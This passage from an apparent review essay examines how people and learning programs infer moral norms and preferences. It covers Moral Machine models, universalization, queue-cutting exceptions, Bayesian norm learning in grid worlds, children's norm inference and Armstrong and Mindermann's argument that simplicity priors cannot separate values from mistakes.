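| Hybrid with further comparisons and combinations of them | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The hybrid model comes within 1.2 percentage points of the network. Even a table of the most common answer to each dilemma, built from the same decisions it predicts, gets a fifth of them wrong because people disagree.

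The network's extra accuracy justifies its extra length only when there is enough data. According to Agrawal and colleagues' measures of fit, the network saves about 0.038 bits per decision compared with the hybrid model. If each parameter takes 32 bits to write down, the network's own description is about 95,000 bits longer. It therefore gives the shorter total description only after about 2.5 million decisions. A child would have to observe nearly 700 decisions a day for ten years to reach that. In the study, the simple models did better than the network on small samples and worse on large ones.

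Agrawal and colleagues improved the hybrid model by looking for dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. They compared it with the network rather than the raw data because some of the data were misleading. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent did so. A learner that had to fit every answer would have added a clause for that one case.

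The comparisons with the network showed that people put humans before animals regardless of the traffic signals. People can state this principle in a few words, but in terms of the network's raw inputs it is at least as complex as an interaction between 20 variables. They were less willing to apply it to criminals. In a follow-up experiment, participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals at rates 11 to 28 per cent lower than those for other people. Participants also penalised a group of children less for crossing illegally when no adult was with them.

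These results support the claim that people's verdicts follow a fairly short procedure, at least for these dilemmas. But the website's designers built every dilemma from 20 types of character, the car's position and a crossing signal, so a rule could depend on little else. Everyday moral problems don't come with a list of the relevant features. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* uses the same method outside morality, on choices between options with several attributes. Guided by Centaur, a large model of human behaviour, it also arrives at a simple model that predicts as well as Centaur does.

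Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, tried to learn the relevant features from more varied cases. They wrote 50 short scenarios for each of six kinds of act, such as stealing, euthanasia and killing to protect someone, and asked 101 people whether they blamed the person in each scenario, supported them or were neutral. In one scenario, a farmer shot a stranger walking towards his barn late at night, and 59 per cent supported him while 18 per cent blamed him. An algorithm then grouped scenarios with similar verdicts, and a language model listed features that scenarios in a group shared, such as an armed attacker. The system learned a weight for each feature and used the weights to predict verdicts.

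The system matched the majority verdict in about 60 per cent of scenarios, compared with about 30 per cent when the researchers asked the same language models for a verdict directly. With three possible verdicts, 30 per cent is no better than guessing, so the comparison overstates how well the system did. Some of its errors may come from noisy data, since only about 17 people judged each scenario. It did better on euthanasia and killing to protect than on stealing and illegal protest. A few weighted features therefore explain much of how context changes a verdict, but the evidence for a short description is weaker here than in the Moral Machine, where the experimenters fixed the features in advance.

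### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

A short procedure can generate many rules. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studies one that people express by asking "what if everybody did that?" The paper proposes that people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, rather than if everyone did it. The literal question would make it wrong to become a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone became one. Letting everyone feel free to become a dentist does no harm, because most people don't want to.

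In their model, n is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, and U(n) is how well things go overall if n people do it. The probability that someone finds the act acceptable is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

where τ measures how much the difference in outcomes matters and β is a general leaning towards or against acceptance.

Levine and colleagues tested this with a story about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches more fish. The lake can support a few people using it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. When the others had no interest in catching more fish, 76 per cent of participants thought it was acceptable for John to use it. When the others would have liked to use it but held back to protect the fish, only 44 per cent did. John's act has the same consequences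 in both versions, and neither has a rule against the hook, so a model based only on actual outcomes or existing rules does not predict the difference.

Another experiment tested whether participants were just inferring a norm from the others' restraint. In both versions, the others refused to use the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing. Acceptance was 93 per cent when the hook could never harm the fish population and 51 per cent when widespread use would destroy it. An inferred norm against the hook would have affected acceptance equally in both versions.

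Not everyone reasons this way. When 350 participants each judged the story with several different numbers of interested people, 55 per cent always accepted John's act and 18 per cent always rejected it. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people became large enough to harm the fish. Levine and colleagues fitted their equation only to this last group, so its good fit applies to about a quarter of participants. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar pattern in a simpler story about taking stones from a path, although about four in five gave the same answer whether or not other children also wanted stones.

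The equation is short, but using it requires knowing how many people want to fish and how a lake responds to fishing. If a learner already has this knowledge for other reasons, it adds nothing to the length of the norm. The procedure also needs an inductive bias to select which freedom to consider. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the freedom could be "everybody may use the hook", "everybody named John may use the hook" or "everybody may use the hook on 17 July". Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose between these. A simplicity prior would favour the first, which is the one that explains their results.

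Once someone has reached a verdict, she can store it as a rule, such as "don't use the hooks", and pass it on. The rule is easier to apply than the procedure, but it will give the wrong answer if the lake recovers or most of the fishermen leave.

### Exceptions to the queue

The same problem arises with familiar rules. Almost everyone accepts that people should wait their turn in a queue but can think of exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) analysed 301 people's answers about whether it was acceptable to go to the front in 25 situations at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. If people applied only the rule "don't cut", they would reject every case. A slightly longer rule would let people cut only if they did not want the main thing the queue was for. At the deli, that rule would make a diabetic who urgently needed sugar wait but let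 someone with questions about next week's catering order go first.

Neither rule explained the answers. The proportion of people who accepted cutting varied gradually across situations instead of falling into two clear groups. This is good evidence against a single short rule that everyone shares, but weaker evidence against individuals using short rules, because each person answered only yes or no. Goodman and colleagues' work on categories suggested that a group can look undecided when each member has settled on a different short rule. Awad and colleagues take the gradual variation as a sign that people do not use a simple rule, but that conclusion is a little too quick.

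Awad and colleagues also asked participants how cutting would affect the people in the queue, the person who cut, and everyone concerned if all people in that situation did the same. The last rating correlated most strongly with the verdicts. How much the person who cut would benefit had no detectable effect. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a related experiment with 403 people that varied how long the person would delay the queue, how badly off she would be if she had to wait, and whether cutting would defeat the queue's purpose.

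A learner can represent an exception by adding a clause to the rule, such as "unless someone needs sugar urgently", or by deriving the exception from a reason behind the rule. If a separate emergency clause takes 3 bits per rule, the emergency clauses alone take 300 bits in a community with 100 rules. A single principle that a rule does not apply when following it would do far more harm than breaking it might take 30 bits, which would be shorter than separate clauses once it covered more than ten rules.

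Knowing the reason for a rule also helps with exceptions too rare to learn from examples, such as crossing the lawn to help someone who has collapsed. If a newcomer knows that the rule exists to protect the grass, and that a life matters more than grass, she can work out the exception in advance.

People's judgments about unfamiliar cases can help distinguish the two representations, because nobody can have stored a clause for a situation that nobody has imagined. Levine and colleagues (2024) used such cases to test what they call virtual bargaining, in which people imagine what those affected would agree to if they could negotiate. In one story, a stranger offers a man money to paint his neighbour's house blue without asking the neighbour. They conclude that people sometimes use virtual bargaining to decide whether to break a rule, and that neither rules nor outcomes alone can explain their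 participants' answers.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to the interpretation of rules. A sign that says "emergency vehicles only" may no longer matter once the emergency is over. Someone who treats the sign as the stored result of an agreement can work this out even though its wording hasn't changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar contrast in the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. The constitution gives predictability and ease of checking as advantages of clear rules, and adaptability to new situations as an advantage of judgement.

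Rules remain useful because working out what everyone would agree to takes time. Levine and colleagues (2024) point out that a good rule must be general enough to reuse and specific enough to guide action. "Maximise profits" always applies in a company, but does not help an employee choose printer paper. A rule to buy the more expensive paper when a client needs print-outs by Tuesday settles that choice, but applies to hardly any other case. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, are developing a probabilistic model of how people with limited time and effort approximate what everyone would agree to.

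A single reason may not account for every exception. Awad and colleagues expect people to let a diner skip the queue for a refill of tap water but not for another soda, even though both may delay the queue equally. The length of the delay can't explain that difference, but the purpose of the queue might, since it is for people who are buying something. Participants also judged cutting in line differently at the airport than at the deli or the bathroom, and Awad and colleagues suggest that people sometimes treat a rule as inviolable without considering the consequences. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that describing good consequences shifted language models towards breaking most of the rules it tested, but had almost no effect for "do not cheat". If people are similar, a learner needs to know how firmly they hold each rule as well as their reasons for making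 exceptions.

Reasoning about harm and benefit helps least with silly rules. An Awá man who runs out of dark feathers has to know whether the other villagers would accept bright ones. He can't work this out from the consequences, because an arrow with bright feathers flies just as well and harms nobody.

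## Telling a shared norm from a personal desire

A newcomer to an Awá village can't deduce the rule about using dark feathers on arrows, but she can notice that nearly every man's arrows have them. To treat this as evidence of a norm, she has to assume that norms apply to everyone in a setting, while desires vary from person to person. If the men chose by taste alone, she would expect more of them to use bright feathers.

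Under this assumption, the number of people observed matters more than how often each one acts. Suppose a newcomer to the park thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a norm against crossing the lawn. Without a norm, 30 per cent of people like gravel and always take it, and the rest always cross. With a norm, 90 per cent always go round. If she sees one woman go round on five different days, the probability of a norm rises only to 14 per cent. The woman's behaviour is just three times as probable with a norm as without one, because a liking for gravel would explain all five detours. If she sees five different people go round once each, each person triples the odds, and the probability rises to 93 per cent.

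Comparing description lengths gives the same result. Without a norm, the newcomer has to assume that each walker separately likes gravel, which takes about 1.7 bits per walker. The norm takes 4.3 bits to state once, plus 0.15 bits for each walker who complies. From the third walker on, the norm is the shorter explanation.

People can also share desires, and then the argument fails. On a wet day, perhaps 90 per cent of people would take the gravel even without a norm, so their detours leave the odds of a norm unchanged, however many she sees. People who act against their own interests are much better evidence. If only 10 per cent of walkers in rubber boots would take the gravel without a norm, each one who does multiplies the odds by nine, and two of them raise the probability of a norm from 5 to 81 per cent. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*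 (2024) makes a similar distinction. A convention spreads only by the weight of precedent, so it can't stop people from doing what they would otherwise prefer. When people do forgo what they would prefer, a learner has reason to suspect something stronger than a convention.

### How people think norms and desires cause behaviour

Tan and Ong tested whether people separate norms from desires when they judge the diner who leaves a tray and the pedestrian who drops paper. They recruited 200 Americans online and compared three models of how an observer might think norms work:

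- In the full model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their behaviour directly.
- In the joint-effect model, norms and desires both affect behaviour, but the norm doesn't change what people want. This roughly matches Kant's separation of duty from desire.
- In the desire-mediated model, a norm affects behaviour only by changing what people want. This matches Hume's view that only desires move people to act.

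They also tested a version with desires but no norms, and another with norms but no desires.

Each participant saw both scenes but answered only one of five sets of questions about each. Four of the sets supplied the models' inputs, such as how likely the norm was to exist and how likely someone who did not want to return a tray was to return it anyway. From these answers, Tan and Ong calculated what an observer should conclude after seeing each act. They then compared the results with the conclusions of a fifth group, of about 50 people per scene. The correlations were:

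| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint-effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire-mediated | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In the tray scene, the desire-only model did exactly as well as the full model, so this scene gives no evidence that observers need the idea of a norm. The full model did slightly worse than the other two models that combined norms with desires, but each correlation covers only a handful of average judgments, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. In the littering scene, however, the desire-only model did much worse than the full model.

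Tan and Ong suggest that littering separates the models because prohibitions tend to conflict with what people want. In the lawn example, suppose an observer thinks a norm against crossing is as likely as not, and that 40 per cent of people would want to cross if it existed and 60 per cent if it didn't. If only desires affect behaviour, and people do what they want 90 per cent of the time, seeing someone cross lowers the probability of the norm only to 42 per cent, because many people would want to cross despite the norm. Now suppose the norm also restrains people directly, so that only 40 per cent of those who want to cross do so, along with 5 per cent of those who don't want to. Seeing someone cross then lowers the probability to 25 per cent. The desire-mediated model made the first kind of mistake about littering, leaving the probability of the norm higher after a violation than participants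 did.

The answers to the input questions are better evidence for the full model, because they address each causal link separately. In both scenes, participants thought a norm would change what people wanted. They also thought it would change what people did even if their desires stayed the same.

The experiment is less informative about whether people assume that norms are shared. None of the models allowed the norm to differ between the two people in a scene, so a high correlation can't confirm that participants assumed it was the same for both. The best evidence for this assumption is that an onlooker's reprimand restored participants' belief in a norm that the diner had just ignored, which makes sense if they thought one norm covered both people. Tan and Ong also chose familiar norms that many participants were already certain of, which made it hard to detect any rise in belief when someone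 complied.

A shared norm may restrain some people less than others. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) models observers who interpret a pair's actions by weighing the reward, the effort and a social cost that shrinks as the pair become closer. If two people drink from the same cup, they may be close, or they may have only one cup. A learner who assumes that the norm against sharing cups restrains everyone equally could mistake a couple's behaviour for evidence that no such norm exists.

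### Inferring norms from agents that plan

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built the assumption of shared norms into a program that observes several agents over hundreds of steps as they gather apples in a grid world. Apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some areas are marked as particular agents' territory, and each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

The program represents each norm as a logical rule. A prohibition names a kind of action and a result that the action must not have. For example, an agent must not move onto a square that holds apples and lies in another agent's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if an agent looks like a cleaner and more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, the agent must clean the river within 20 steps.

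The learner works out how probable an action is under a norm by calculating how an agent following that norm would plan. The agent normally plans to collect as much reward as possible. An apple adds 1, each action subtracts 0.01 and each broken prohibition subtracts 1. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to pursuing the obligation's goal, but still counts the penalty for breaking prohibitions. The noisy-rationality formula, with β at 1, turns the value of each possible action into a probability. An agent that wants apples would be unlikely to walk past a neighbour's apples unless a norm prohibited taking them, so each time an agent walks past them, the norm becomes more probable.

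The 68 candidate norms could be in force in any combination, which makes 2⁶⁸, or about 300 billion billion, possible sets. The learner can't compare them all, so it updates its belief in each norm separately, by calculating how probable everyone's actions would be if that norm were the only one. It also assumes that the other agents already know the norms, so it doesn't have to infer what each of them believes.

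In the main experiment, one learner spent 300 steps with three experienced agents who followed the same five norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a norm as learned when its probability reached 95 per cent. They measured recall, which is the share of the real norms that the learner acquired, and precision, which is the share of its acquired norms that were real. The last two columns are rough figures implied by these averages:

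| Steps | Recall | Precision | Real norms learned | False norms learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 3 | 4 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4 | 8 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4 | 9 |

The learner found most of the real norms within 300 steps, whereas programs that learn norms by trial and error can need millions. But it also acquired about two false norms for every real one, and that ratio grew the longer it watched. When only one real norm was in force, it still acquired about nine false ones.

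### Where the false norms came from

Some of the false norms were side effects of the environment. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely became very dirty. The learner mistook this for a norm that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty. A learner could guard against this mistake by checking whether anyone had an opportunity to break the supposed rule.

Other false norms overlapped. Suppose the rules "never cross" and "not when wet" each start with a probability of 5 per cent, as every candidate did in this study. Three walkers in boots then go round the wet lawn, and each detour is nine times as probable under either rule as under no rule. A learner that updates the rules separately gives each a probability of 97 per cent and accepts both. One rule is enough to explain the detours, so a learner that updates the rules jointly gives each 51 per cent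 and accepts neither until it has observed what people do on a dry day.

Some overlapping rules are harmless. If cleaners must clean the river when it is 30 per cent dirty, they must also clean it when it is 40 per cent dirty, so a learner that accepts both rules will still behave correctly. Precision therefore somewhat understates how well the learner does. The supposed ban on moving is a more serious error, because an agent that believed it would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

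The learner also missed one of the real norms, which required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Its average confidence in this norm was only 40 per cent after 300 steps. To pay, a farmer had to run after its cleaner, and the learner often mistook the difficulty of complying for the absence of a norm. People usually recognise that someone who can't repay a debt still owes it. A learner that looked for attempts as well as successes could treat the farmer's chase as evidence of the obligation.

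### A bias in the list of candidates

In their appendix, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give every candidate rule the same prior probability of 5 per cent, whether it has one condition or three, so the learner had no preference for short rules. Its inductive bias came from the list of candidates. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated rules with up to three parameters from the things agents could observe, and excluded any whose conditions could never occur or always held. The learner could therefore never acquire a rule that needed four parameters, however much evidence it had.

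Giving every rule on a list the same prior favours the kinds of norm with more versions on the list. This list has 21 obligations to clean the river, one for each combination of seven levels of dirt and three roles, but only one general ban on entering land that isn't one's own. The learner starts with a 66 per cent probability that at least one of the cleaning obligations is in force, compared with 5 per cent for the ban. Dividing the dirt scale into finer levels would raise the first figure further without any change in the agents.

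A simplicity prior would probably not have prevented most of the errors that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe. The false ban on moving when the river is very dirty has only one condition, so it is among the shortest rules on the list. Rules that differ only in the level of dirt are equally long, so a penalty for length wouldn't favour any of them over the others. The learner would have gained more by considering overlapping norms together and checking whether anyone could have broken a supposed rule.

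### Norms that apply to only some people

When a norm covers only one role, a newcomer has fewer people to learn it from. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave six agents, two in each role, limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that had to learn the norms. A prohibition that applied to everyone survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, since each newcomer could learn it from the other five. But a newcomer could learn an obligation specific to its role from only one other agent. The group forgot these obligations, and even lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them.

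The way the agents handled uncertainty may also have contributed. Every ten steps, they randomly chose a new set of norms to follow, favouring those they thought more probable. An agent that had set out to clean the river might therefore give up halfway, leaving the others with less evidence that cleaning it was an obligation.

The assumption that norms are shared can also create norms. Three learners with no established norms tentatively began to follow some, treated one another's behaviour as evidence of shared norms, and came to agree on a common set. Many of these norms were silly rules. A learner in such a group that correctly inferred that a norm now existed would still be wrong to conclude that the norm must have served some purpose from the start.

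### Learning from compliance and from sanctions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents did not punish one another in these experiments, so the learner relied on what others did. Leibo and colleagues instead define behaviour as normative when a general pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages the alternative, and they expect newcomers to adopt norms by observing those sanctions. But where nearly everyone complies, a newcomer may see very few sanctions, and if she can't learn from compliance, she may have to break a norm to discover it.

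*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current language models learn hidden norms. The model spends 200 steps as a newcomer pursuing its own task in a simulated place, such as a café or a clothes shop, where one of 50 arbitrary norms applies to everyone. A red cross immediately marks anyone who breaks it. In later trials, the best model tested, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation 55 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44 per cent of the time, but 91 per cent when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it.

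The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It watched other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised its belief only after receiving a penalty itself. Every violation brought an immediate red cross, so one unpunished move should have been enough to reject the rule. Most human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on others' behaviour and their own violations.

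### Children who infer a norm from one act

Three-year-olds sometimes infer a norm from a single act, without seeing anyone else comply or anyone punished. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) tested this in two experiments with 48 children each. An adult did something arbitrary with unfamiliar objects, such as using a flat piece of wood to push a damaged snail shell along a table. A puppet then got much the same result in a different way, and the researchers recorded whether the child objected.

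Some children saw the adult demonstrate the action to them. Others happened to see a stranger do it deliberately at another table, or do it by accident and say "Oops!". In the first experiment, the objects came from the adult's own bag. In the second, they were junk from a rubbish bag, so that nothing about them suggested a proper use. Children objected in these shares of trials:

| What the child saw | Objects from the adult's bag | Junk from a rubbish bag |
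|---|---|---|
| A demonstration for the child | 39% | 23% |
| A stranger's deliberate act | 28% | 20% |
| A stranger's accident | 9% | 5% |

It makes sense for a learner trying to separate norms from other causes to treat deliberate acts and accidents differently. An accident is about as likely whether or not a norm exists, so it provides no evidence either way. A deliberate act with no obvious purpose is harder to explain by what the person wanted, which makes a norm more plausible. Schmidt and colleagues think children infer norms from deliberate acts that seem to be ends in themselves, not from every deliberate act they see.

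There was no norm, so any child who inferred one made the same kind of error as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program. It is less clear how many children did. The children objected in only a minority of trials, although Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some were too shy to intervene. The researchers also counted several kinds of response as objections, from "You should not do it this way!" to showing the puppet what the adult had done. A child who did only the latter may not have thought that everyone had to use the adult's method.

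Other evidence suggests that children of about this age do distinguish norms from personal desires. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to choose items for a tea party. The children then heard someone endorse different items, either as the conventional choice or as a personal preference. They were more likely to give up their own choice after hearing a norm than after hearing a preference. This was true even when the speaker was another child, so deference to adults does not explain the difference. A stated norm is easier to recognise than one that children have to infer. However, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, report that children also infer norms about helping others from brief exposure to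 a new environment, and change their own behaviour to match.

### Copying needless steps

Children also copy steps that do nothing to achieve a goal, which psychologists call over-imitation. Researchers first observed it in three- and four-year-olds who watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, later studies found it in adults and across cultures, but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans, which leave out steps they recognise as irrelevant.

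A step that looks needless to a child could be a norm, or it could be useful in a way the child does not understand. *Reading the Room* favours the view that children over-imitate because they take the step to be a norm. It cites a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues in which children copied irrelevant actions less when doing so had a drawback. This fits a learner who weighs a possible norm against other considerations. A child who thought the step was necessary to get the reward would have had more reason to copy it despite the drawback. *Reading the Room* found that language models, by contrast, kept copying other agents' quirks even when this used up the words they needed for their answers.

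Children may also over-imitate without inferring a norm. The dual-process study found that children copied kind and unkind people equally at first, and preferred to copy the kind ones only once they knew of more than one solution. Some copying may therefore be a default that children use before they have considered why the other person acted that way. If so, a child's copying of an act is weak evidence that she thinks a norm requires it, and her objections when someone else leaves it out are more informative.

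## Why simplicity cannot separate what people value from their mistakes

A woman cuts across the lawn every day on her way to work. On wet days she arrives with mud on her shoes and scrapes it off, looking annoyed. She may care more about saving two minutes than about her shoes, or she may care more about her shoes but forget about the mud every morning. She takes the same route either way. Someone who wants to help her needs to know which explanation is right, because she would welcome a reminder to go round only if she had forgotten about the mud.

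Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a simplicity prior could settle questions like this. They treat behaviour as the result of a planner applied to a reward function. A person's policy, π, specifies what she does in every situation. If her planner is p and her reward function is R, then

p(R) = π

A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if together they produce exactly her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the whole policy, so more observation can't help. Observing her on a dry day could distinguish "never cross" from "not when wet", but this learner already knows what she does on every kind of day.

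### Any reward function fits any behaviour

For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To find the likelihood of a policy given a reward function, a learner has to add up the contributions of all the planners the person might have:

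P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum cannot be computed without P(p), a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that what is does not imply what ought to be without a further assumption.

A helper that doesn't know the reward function can cause high regret, which is the difference between the reward a person could have had and the reward she gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a completely ignorant helper does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible for some reward function. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the helper picks one of two routes for the woman. At worst she gets −1 when she could have had 1, a regret of 2. If the helper tosses a coin, the worst expected regret is 1, and no other method does better.

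### Three degenerate pairs

A simplicity prior usually rescues a learner from this kind of result, because it makes most of the strange explanations improbable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here because some strange explanations are very short. They construct three, which they call degenerate:

- The indifferent planner returns the policy whatever the reward function is, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
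- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The woman on the lawn faces two situations, dry grass and wet grass, and crosses in both. Suppose the truth is that she likes the short cut when the grass is dry and hates it when the grass is wet, but always plans as though the grass were dry. Going round has a reward of 0 in every row of this table:

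| Planner | Reward for crossing dry grass | Reward for crossing wet grass | Best route according to the reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful: picks the route that would be best on dry grass | 1 | −1 | Cross when dry, go round when wet |
| Indifferent: crosses regardless | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy: picks the highest reward | 1 | 1 | Always cross |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest reward | −1 | −1 | Always go round |
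| Forgetful, negated: picks the route that would be worst on dry grass | −1 | 1 | Go round when dry, cross when wet |

All five pairs predict that she crosses every day. The last pair comes from reversing the signs of both the true planner and reward function, and the two reversals cancel. If a helper relied on that pair, it would send her the wrong way every day.

### The complexity argument

Write K(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Take any compatible pair. A program that outputs the pair needs only a short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output the policy. If that instruction takes a bits, then

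K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

In the other direction, a program that outputs the policy needs only a few more lines to output a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, those lines say "ignore the reward function and return this policy", followed by a reward function of zero. If they take b bits, then

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

This holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest, so the indifferent pair is at most a + b bits longer than the shortest explanation of the person's behaviour, however complicated she is. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

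Negation takes even less code. If a program outputs a planner and a reward function, adding a short instruction to reverse both signs makes it output their negatives. The same instruction turns the negatives back into the originals, so the shortest programs for the two pairs differ in length by at most the length of that instruction.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c bits. They prove that in such a language, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, and every pair differs in length from its negative by at most c bits.

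Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. A measure that also counts running time doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, which only has to run the policy. Penalising complicated reward functions favours a reward function of zero, and penalising complicated planners favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest can shift complexity between planner and reward function as required.

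### What they prove and what they conjecture

These proofs don't establish that the pair we would endorse, such as the forgetful walker who hates mud, is much longer than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann present that claim as a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

They first argue that a sensible account of human error contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, people's offers for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers. An account of this bias has to include its size and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, so a sensible pair has to include many choices that the policy leaves open. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour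 to values, without success.

The first of these arguments shows that the endorsed pair is long, but people's behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces the woman's behaviour may work by representing what she wants and how she plans. If so, the endorsed pair is as short as any. The indifferent planner would be slightly longer, because it would have to contain her real planner and reward function to compute what she does.

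The argument may also seem to rule out using simplicity to choose between physical laws, as physicists do, because any history of the universe fits a law that changes nothing, applied to initial conditions that list everything that will ever happen. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two authors, gives a reason to treat the cases differently. If two physical theories make all the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. But a helper may have to do opposite things depending on which of two reward functions it accepts, even when both fit the same behaviour.

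A better argument for the conjecture is that the endorsed pair determines both the woman's behaviour and how far each of her actions falls short of what she wants. Under the greedy pair, this shortfall is always zero. Because the endorsed pair determines both, it must be at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs the behaviour and the shortfalls. That makes it longer than the degenerate pairs unless a short program can calculate the shortfalls from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a program, which makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. The brain may also contain nothing that corresponds neatly to a planner and a reward function, in which case the shortest program for someone's behaviour might not divide up this way.

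The result about negation doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the endorsed pair is the shortest of all, its exact opposite is only a few bits longer.

### Whether a few bits matter

A few extra bits can make a large difference under a simplicity prior. If the instruction to reverse both signs takes 10 bits, the prior favours the original pair over its negative by about 1,000 to 1. The two pairs make the same predictions, so no evidence will reduce those odds. A learner that initially favoured the right pair would therefore be quite safe from adopting its negative.

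But whether the right pair is shorter depends on the language used to describe it. Engineers often describe a planner as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward. In a language with "pick the lowest" as a primitive, a planner that seeks low numbers is shorter than one that seeks high numbers. A person would read those numbers as costs, but a machine that maximised them would do the opposite of what people want.

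Many other pairs are only partly wrong. Suppose a person has 30 habits, each of which could be a taste or a mistake, and the correct classification of each habit is one bit shorter than the incorrect one. The odds of classifying each habit correctly are then 2 to 1, and the probability of getting all 30 right is (2/3)³⁰, or about one in 190,000. With a 10-bit advantage for each habit, that probability would be 97 per cent.

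Simplicity may also favour treating a mistake as a value. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. "She likes smoking" is a shorter explanation of her behaviour than "she wants to stop, but gives in to temptation".

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in some languages. For example, a language could use one symbol for the endorsed pair and thousands for every other pair. They can exclude such languages only by calling them unreasonable, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. People may well think in a language that makes sensible explanations short, with primitives such as "wants", "forgets" and "is tempted". "Forgets" would shorten the true explanation of the woman's route, just as "damages the lawn" shortened a rule about wet weekend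 mornings. A simplicity prior might then work quite well, but only because the language already contained a judgment about what counts as a mistake.

### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Most learners avoid the worst of these problems by assuming that people tend to choose what they want. This excludes the indifferent planner, which would cross the lawn even if crossing were fatal, and planners that seek out the worst option. But the assumption still allows the reward function in the greedy pair, because a perfectly rational planner with a reward for whatever the woman does also produces her behaviour, and the learner would conclude that she likes walking through mud.

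Restricting the reward function is of limited help. If it can depend only on time and the mud on her shoes, the learner will still be wrong, because it will conclude that she would rather save time than keep her shoes clean.

The greedy pair can also explain her annoyance, or a remark such as "I wish I'd gone round", because frowning and speaking are behaviour too and the pair can include a reward for them. A learner that takes the remark as evidence of what she wants is assuming that people usually mean what they say.

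Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand and can call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

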